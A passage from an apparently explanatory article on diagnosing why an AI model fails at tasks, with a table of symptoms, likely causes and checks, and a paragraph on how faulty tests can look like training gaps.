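| Precise requests succeed, but brief ones fail | Training instructions give too much detail | Word the same tasks both ways |
| Short jobs succeed, but long ones fail | Training has too few long tasks | Compare success rates by number of steps |
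| The model does well with simulated users but not with people | The simulated users are too cooperative | Have people repeat some of the tasks |
| Work passes the grader, but users redo it | The grader ignores something users value | Compare its scores with users' corrections |
| A kind of request disappears from the log | Users have given up on it, or no longer need it | Ask them, and test those tasks directly |

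A faulty test can produce several of these signs even when training coverage is good. If the test for tax forms uses last year's rates, a model that gives correct answers will seem to need more practice. Faults like this are common enough to check for first. In October 2026, Epoch AI judged four benchmarks and found three of them flawed. Reading a few dozen failed attempts can show whether the model or the test was wrong, and it takes much less work than building hundreds of new training tasks.
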